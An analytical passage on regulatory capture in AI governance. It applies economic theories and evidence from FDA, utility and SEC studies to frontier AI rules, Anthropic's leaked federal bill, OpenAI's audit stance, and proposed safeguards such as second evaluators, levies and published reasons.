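George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries offer politicians votes and money in exchange for favorable regulation, such as subsidies, price floors or protection from new competitors. The firms usually win because each has a lot at stake, while each consumer loses too little to notice. Sam Peltzman added in 1976 that politicians also lose support when consumers suffer, so they don't give an industry everything it wants, and they give it less if voters start to care more about the issue.

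Stigler and Peltzman said little about information, but Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole made it central in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their theory, Congress hires an agency because the agency can learn things about the firm that Congress can't, which gives the firm a reason to pay the agency to hide what it has learned. A working-paper version argues that the groups with the most power are those that gain from Congress's ignorance, not necessarily those willing to pay the most, because an agency can hide evidence more easily than it can invent it.

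Officials can also favour an industry without being paid to. If everyone who understands a technology works for the firms that make it, an honest official will learn from those people which dangers are serious and which rules are workable. She may reach the same conclusions as a corrupt colleague, and a ban on gifts won't prevent that. Relying on firms in this way is risky because, in Callander and Li's theory, even well-informed firms speak up only when it benefits them.

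### What a developer would pay for silence

Laffont and Tirole's mechanism applies to the earlier safeguards example, in which a unit of safeguards costs a developer either $2 million or $4 million, with equal probability. A low-cost developer earned a rent of $2 million for every unit in the high-cost option. The example now adds an agency that finds proof of low costs half the time when a developer has them. With proof, the government can order 10 units for $20 million and leave no rent. Without proof, the developer keeps the rent, so it would pay the agency up to that amount to conceal the proof.

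Paying officials is inefficient. Bribery is illegal, and a future job or a favour is a clumsy substitute for cash. Let k be the number of dollars a developer must spend to give officials a benefit they value at one dollar. The agency will report its proof if Congress pays it a reward, s, that is large enough:

k × s ≥ 2 × q<sub>H</sub>,

where q<sub>H</sub> is the number of units in the high-cost option. Congress can therefore offer a bigger reward, or reduce q<sub>H</sub> so that less rent is at stake. Adapting the formula that Armstrong and Sappington derive for a monopoly's price, and giving no weight to the developer's profit or the agency's reward, the best level is

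q<sub>H</sub> = 8 − 2 × (1 − z) − 2z/k,

where z is the chance that the agency finds proof. The term with (1 − z) limits the rent of low-cost developers that the agency fails to expose, and the term with k is the extra cut that guards against capture. With z at one half, and money in millions of dollars:

| Cost of giving officials $1 of benefit | Units in the high-cost option | Reward for proof | Public's average gain |
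|---|---|---|---|
| No amount works | 7 | 0 | 37.25 |
| $4 | 6.75 | 3.4 | 36.4 |
| $2 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 35.6 |
| $1 | 6 | 12 | 34 |

In the last row, the public gets no more than it would with no agency at all, because the reward uses up everything the agency's evidence saves. The public does worse if Congress ignores the danger. If Congress offers 7 units because it trusts the agency, but the agency always hides its proof, the public gets 33.75.

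In this example, most of the protection against capture comes from the reward. When k is 2, Congress could leave the option at 7 units and pay a reward of 7, and the public would lose less than 0.1. Armstrong and Sappington also point out that once Congress has responded to the threat of capture, the threat leaves the firm worse off. Here, the rent of an unexposed low-cost developer falls from 14 to 13. A developer that doesn't plan to corrupt anyone should therefore want outsiders to be able to see that the agency is honest.

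### How ambitious a menu should be

The more an agency's finding changes a developer's terms, the more the developer will pay to influence it. A single rule of 8 units for every developer removes this temptation, because proof of low costs no longer changes a developer's terms, but it gives the public only 32. Laffont and Tirole found that the threat of capture leads to weaker incentives for firms, but usually doesn't eliminate them.

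For AI, the stakes may be too high for a reward to match. In the earlier audit example, hiding a dangerous ability was worth $200 million to a developer. If k is 2, the agency would have to offer $100 million for exposing it, and no legislature will pay that. Lowering the stakes would mean imposing only a short delay on a dangerous model, which defeats the purpose.

A reward could also distort the evidence. In the theory, officials can't forge proof, but a judgment that a model is dangerous depends partly on how someone ran and scored the tests. An agency that earned a bonus for every danger it found would find too many. Rewards are safer for results that another team can reproduce.

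Regulators should therefore limit officials' discretion where they can. This is another reason to prefer the cautious menu, which offers a modest bonus for exceeding a common rule, over one that lets officials excuse a developer from half of its obligations. If the law requires the same test of every frontier model, no official can sell an exemption from it. The developer still has a lot at stake in the result, so more than one team has to see it.

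Capture also complicates the case for long commitments. Promising not to tighten the rules encourages developers to report candidly, but Armstrong and Sappington note that a captured regulator could use such promises to bind its honest successors. A safe harbour for a single reported model carries less of this risk than a promise that covers everything a developer releases for five years.

### Electricity regulators, elected and appointed

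Voters elect utility regulators in about a dozen American states, while in most others the governor or legislature appoints them. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate (2003) reasoned that voters choosing a governor think about issues like schools and taxes, so the governor can appoint regulators who please the utilities without losing many votes. Candidates for utility regulator, by contrast, campaign mostly on utility bills. Comparing states over several decades, Besley and Coate found lower household electricity prices where voters elected regulators.

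The lower electricity prices in states with elected regulators are good evidence that a regulator's political incentives affect decisions, though few states changed systems, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. The gap also doesn't prove that appointed regulators were captured, since elected ones may have set prices too low. John Formby, Banamber Mishra and Paul Thistle found in 1995 that utilities in states with elected regulators had lower bond ratings, which makes it more expensive for them to borrow for new plants. Elections would be a poor way to choose AI regulators anyway, because voters can't judge a safety case the way they can judge an electricity bill.

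Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi (2007) studied 80 electricity distributors in 13 Latin American countries from 1994 to 2001. In more corrupt countries, firms used more labour and other inputs to deliver the same amount of electricity. Dal Bó and Rossi argue that managers who can profit from political favours spend less effort on running the company. But they measured corruption in each country as a whole, not in the agency that regulated each firm, and badly run governments might cause both corruption and waste.

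### Fees, jobs and advisers at the FDA

American drug companies pay more than $4 million for the review of a new drug application with clinical data, and such fees cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. Companies pay the same amount whether the FDA approves or rejects the drug, so the fee doesn't reward approval. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2003 that reviews became faster because the FDA had more staff, and that who paid for the staff made little difference.

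Drug companies' influence on the FDA is easier to see in the conditions attached to the fees they pay it. Every few years the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry, including the review deadlines that may have led it to approve some drugs too hastily. But hasty approvals would not be evidence that reviewers were trying to please the companies.

Reviewers' later careers raise similar suspicions. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) traced 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies. The study didn't compare those 15 reviewers' decisions with their colleagues', so it doesn't show that the prospect of industry work influenced them. Companies will naturally hire former reviewers to help them get through drug reviews.

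Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members of the FDA's outside advisory committees between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the company under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor, compared with members who had no ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. If half of the members without ties supported a drug, about 60 per cent of the first group and 83 per cent of the second would support it.

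Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no significant bias. Expertise is therefore a poor explanation for bias, because people who advise several companies probably know at least as much as those who advise one. But a company might choose advisers who already like its drug, so this study can't prove that money changed anyone's vote.

Studies of other agencies show that the prospect of a private-sector job can make officials either more lenient or tougher. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that these patents were of lower quality. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Their results mostly suggested that lawyers who wanted private jobs enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill, though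 some lawyers based in Washington seemed more lenient.

| Finding | What it shows | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Household electricity is cheaper under elected regulators | Political incentives influence decisions | The states may differ in other ways |
| Utilities waste more in corrupt countries | Corruption and waste occur together | Weak government causes both |
| Over half of departing cancer-drug reviewers went to industry | Contact | Companies need people who know the review process |
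| Advisers tied to one company vote its way | Probably influence | Companies pick advisers who already agree |
| Patent examiners favour later employers | Influence | Examiners and employers share a specialism |
| SEC lawyers who leave were often tougher | Expertise on display | Able lawyers are tougher and also get better offers |

### Developers and the strength of AI laws

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that overemphasised some goals. They mentioned companies' power to set the agenda in 15 interviews, lobbying and other advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. The experts were giving their opinions about industry influence, which the study did not measure, and at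 the time no American state had a frontier AI law in force.

On 7 December 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the process as a participant in a long post defending the company's record, which appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He recalled concluding in 2024 that SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed, would almost certainly fail unless at least one big AI company supported it or stayed neutral. He said the legislator who wrote SB 53 later had to compromise to get a large company besides Anthropic to support that bill or stay neutral.

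Amodei told this story to explain why Anthropic had settled for less than safety advocates wanted. If the story is accurate, it also supports Stigler's account, because the firms that the law would govern could limit how strict it was. But it is one executive's recollection, and he has an interest in making the compromises look unavoidable. Amodei says he studied the theory of capture at the time and concluded that capture is real in some industries but that critics' claims about it in AI mostly made no sense.

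Critics have also made the opposite charge, that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the company's June proposals would revive this accusation. The proposals don't fit it well. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, they would cover only companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending, and only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. A start-up would face no new barrier until it was large, whereas the firms Stigler described typically used regulation to keep small rivals out.

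### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. As Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports, the bill would let the Commerce Department stop a model only by persuading a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend one. Most of its provisions have both a suspicious and an innocent reading:

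| Provision | Suspicious reading | Innocent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators register but need no licence | Developers can shop for a lenient one | Few teams are qualified, and licensing takes time |
| A court must approve any block, without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators | Dangerous models become harder to stop | The power to halt a model is open to abuse |
| The risk must be imminent and threaten over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | The government has to wait too long | The figures come from California's law |
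| Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incidents | Stricter states lose their power | One national standard is simpler |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that Anthropic's business interests had won. He noted that the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. Hashim also said the draft improved on the rival FRONTIER Act in some areas, including security and the risks of automated AI research, and suggested that Anthropic was protecting itself from an executive branch that had targeted it.

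*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the defence of the bill by Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that policymakers had wanted to see the company's public proposals in legal form, and that the draft left out ideas still in development. He accepted that the bar for blocking a model "can't be so high that the power never gets used", and promised to revise the section that would override state laws. Amodei later said he hadn't read the draft, its override was too broad, and he was responsible for the mistakes.

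The text supports the suspicious reading more than the company's wider record does. In Massachusetts, senators proposed making large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported the plan, putting it at odds with other big technology firms. A company seeking weak rules would be unlikely to do that. But even if the company meant well, congressional offices without enough expertise of their own had turned to a regulated firm for the text of a law, and they could have adopted its blind spots.

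Amodei's best argument, which concerns the courts, is that agencies with arbitrary power over releases are often lax, while those that have to justify their decisions are more rigorous. He may be right about agencies that must justify every decision, but the leaked bill would make Commerce explain itself only when it wanted to stop a model. An official who ignored a warning would not have to explain why, and in Laffont and Tirole's theory a firm wants to buy an official's silence.

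### OpenAI's support for audits

OpenAI's lobbying can also be read in two ways. CBS News reported that the company backs the FRONTIER Act's audits. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that the company objected to the Massachusetts plan and suggested something closer to the yearly audit in Illinois.

OpenAI may have learned from the Hugging Face attack that audits are worth having, and a yearly audit could be more thorough than three hurried ones. A sceptic would say that OpenAI supports audits in general but resists the demanding version. The frequency matters less than who hires the auditor. The FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and the Massachusetts proposal all let developers hire their own auditors, as industrial plants in Gujarat did before the audit experiment there. If OpenAI or Anthropic offered to accept auditors it didn't choose, that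 would be much stronger evidence of good faith than its support for audits.

### Policy authors who joined developers

The Carnegie paper on implementing SB 53, by Ziosi, Singer and others, lists where its contributors now work. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author who also co-led the 2025 California report that proposed "trust but verify", has moved to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the paper and whose framework would protect certified developers from some lawsuits, has moved to OpenAI. Michael Chen, another co-author, went to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports.

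The paper discloses all three moves and states that all three people finished their work on it before they moved. A suspicious reader could still say that people who hope for a job at a developer will avoid offending it, and that a developer gains influence by hiring those who shaped its rules. But few people understand both AI and law, so developers and governments will compete for them, and Chen's move gave the state some of the expertise it needs.

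Like Bien and Prasad's figures, these moves show contact, but showing influence would require checking whether the contributors' advice favoured their later employers more than comparable experts' advice did. The paper's calls for stronger evaluation and better incident reports, at least, do not obviously favour developers.

### Which protections have evidence behind them

Of the ways to protect the regulator's independence, adding a second evaluator has the best support. Random back-checks were part of the package that made Gujarat's auditors more honest, and Armstrong and Sappington cite theories in which an honest regulator can expose a corrupted one. In the safeguards example with k at 2, if two teams hold the same proof and either can earn $6.5 million by revealing it, the developer would have to spend $26 million to silence both, twice the rent it is trying to protect. The teams need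 separate managers and budgets, and each needs its own legal right of access to the model, because the developer can pressure both at once if they depend on its goodwill.

Expertise inside government is the most direct remedy when regulators rely on firms in good faith because they lack the knowledge themselves. No experiment comparable to the one in Gujarat has tested this remedy, but the UK's AI Security Institute is an encouraging precedent. A legislature also needs a few technical staff who can draft a bill, or at least recognise what is missing from one that a company supplies.

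Higher pay helps to recruit such people, though it won't keep them honest without supervision. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky (2003) studied a crackdown on corruption in public hospitals in Buenos Aires. The prices hospitals paid for basic supplies fell by 15 per cent in the first nine months. Better-paid procurement officers got no better prices than others while monitoring was most intense, but they got lower prices once it had eased to a moderate level.

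Evidence for cooling-off periods, which bar officials from joining a regulated firm for a time after they leave office, is mixed. They would have helped at the patent office but might have discouraged some of the SEC's toughest lawyers. Yeon-Koo Che argued in 1995 that the hope of an industry job can make regulators work harder, and even that some collusion may be worth tolerating if it leads them to monitor firms more closely. Tolerating collusion is risky, though, when it could hide a dangerous model. A ban on joining any firm in the industry would drive away the people the agency most needs. A sensible compromise would be to bar officials for a year from joining any developer whose models they had judged, with the government paying their salaries during that year.

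The FDA's experience reasonably supports funding by levy, provided the money comes without negotiated deadlines. In June a draft bill in the US House offered the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years, after which the bill's auditing rules would expire unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*). Developers could then lobby to let the whole system lapse. A permanent levy of 0.1 per cent on combined revenues of $100 billion would raise the same $100 million a year. But only about five companies would pay, and the agency might worry about losing one, so the law should make up any shortfall from general taxes.

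Publishing reasons takes little work and lets outsiders check the regulator's work. Turner and colleagues could expose the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had recorded its assessment of each one. Critics found the Anthropic draft's weaknesses within days of reading it, but they saw it only because it leaked. Legislatures could require companies to publish any bill text they send to lawmakers, and agencies could publish their reasons for clearing a model as well as for blocking one, with secrets removed.

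### Signs of capture that outsiders can check

Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei also says that big technology companies shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Readers don't have to guess at anyone's motives to tell whether an agency is living up to this. Each of the following signs can have an innocent cause, so several together, or one that persists for years, mean more than a single case:

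- **Borrowed evidence.** The agency clears models using only the developer's tests, although it has the power to run its own.
- **Borrowed wording.** Rules repeat a company's submission, including its exemptions, without explaining why.
- **One-sided errors.** When later evidence shows that the agency was wrong, it had nearly always been too lenient. Honest mistakes should sometimes go the other way.
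- **Overruled staff.** Senior officials often reverse technical staff who want a restriction, but seldom those who want to lift one.
- **Unused powers.** The agency knows of violations year after year and hardly ever penalises them, as in Connecticut.
- **Favours before jobs.** Officials were easier on the developer that later hired them than on its rivals. The number who left for industry isn't enough to show this.
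- **Unexplained silence.** The agency receives a warning from an evaluator or whistleblower, takes no action, and publishes no reason.
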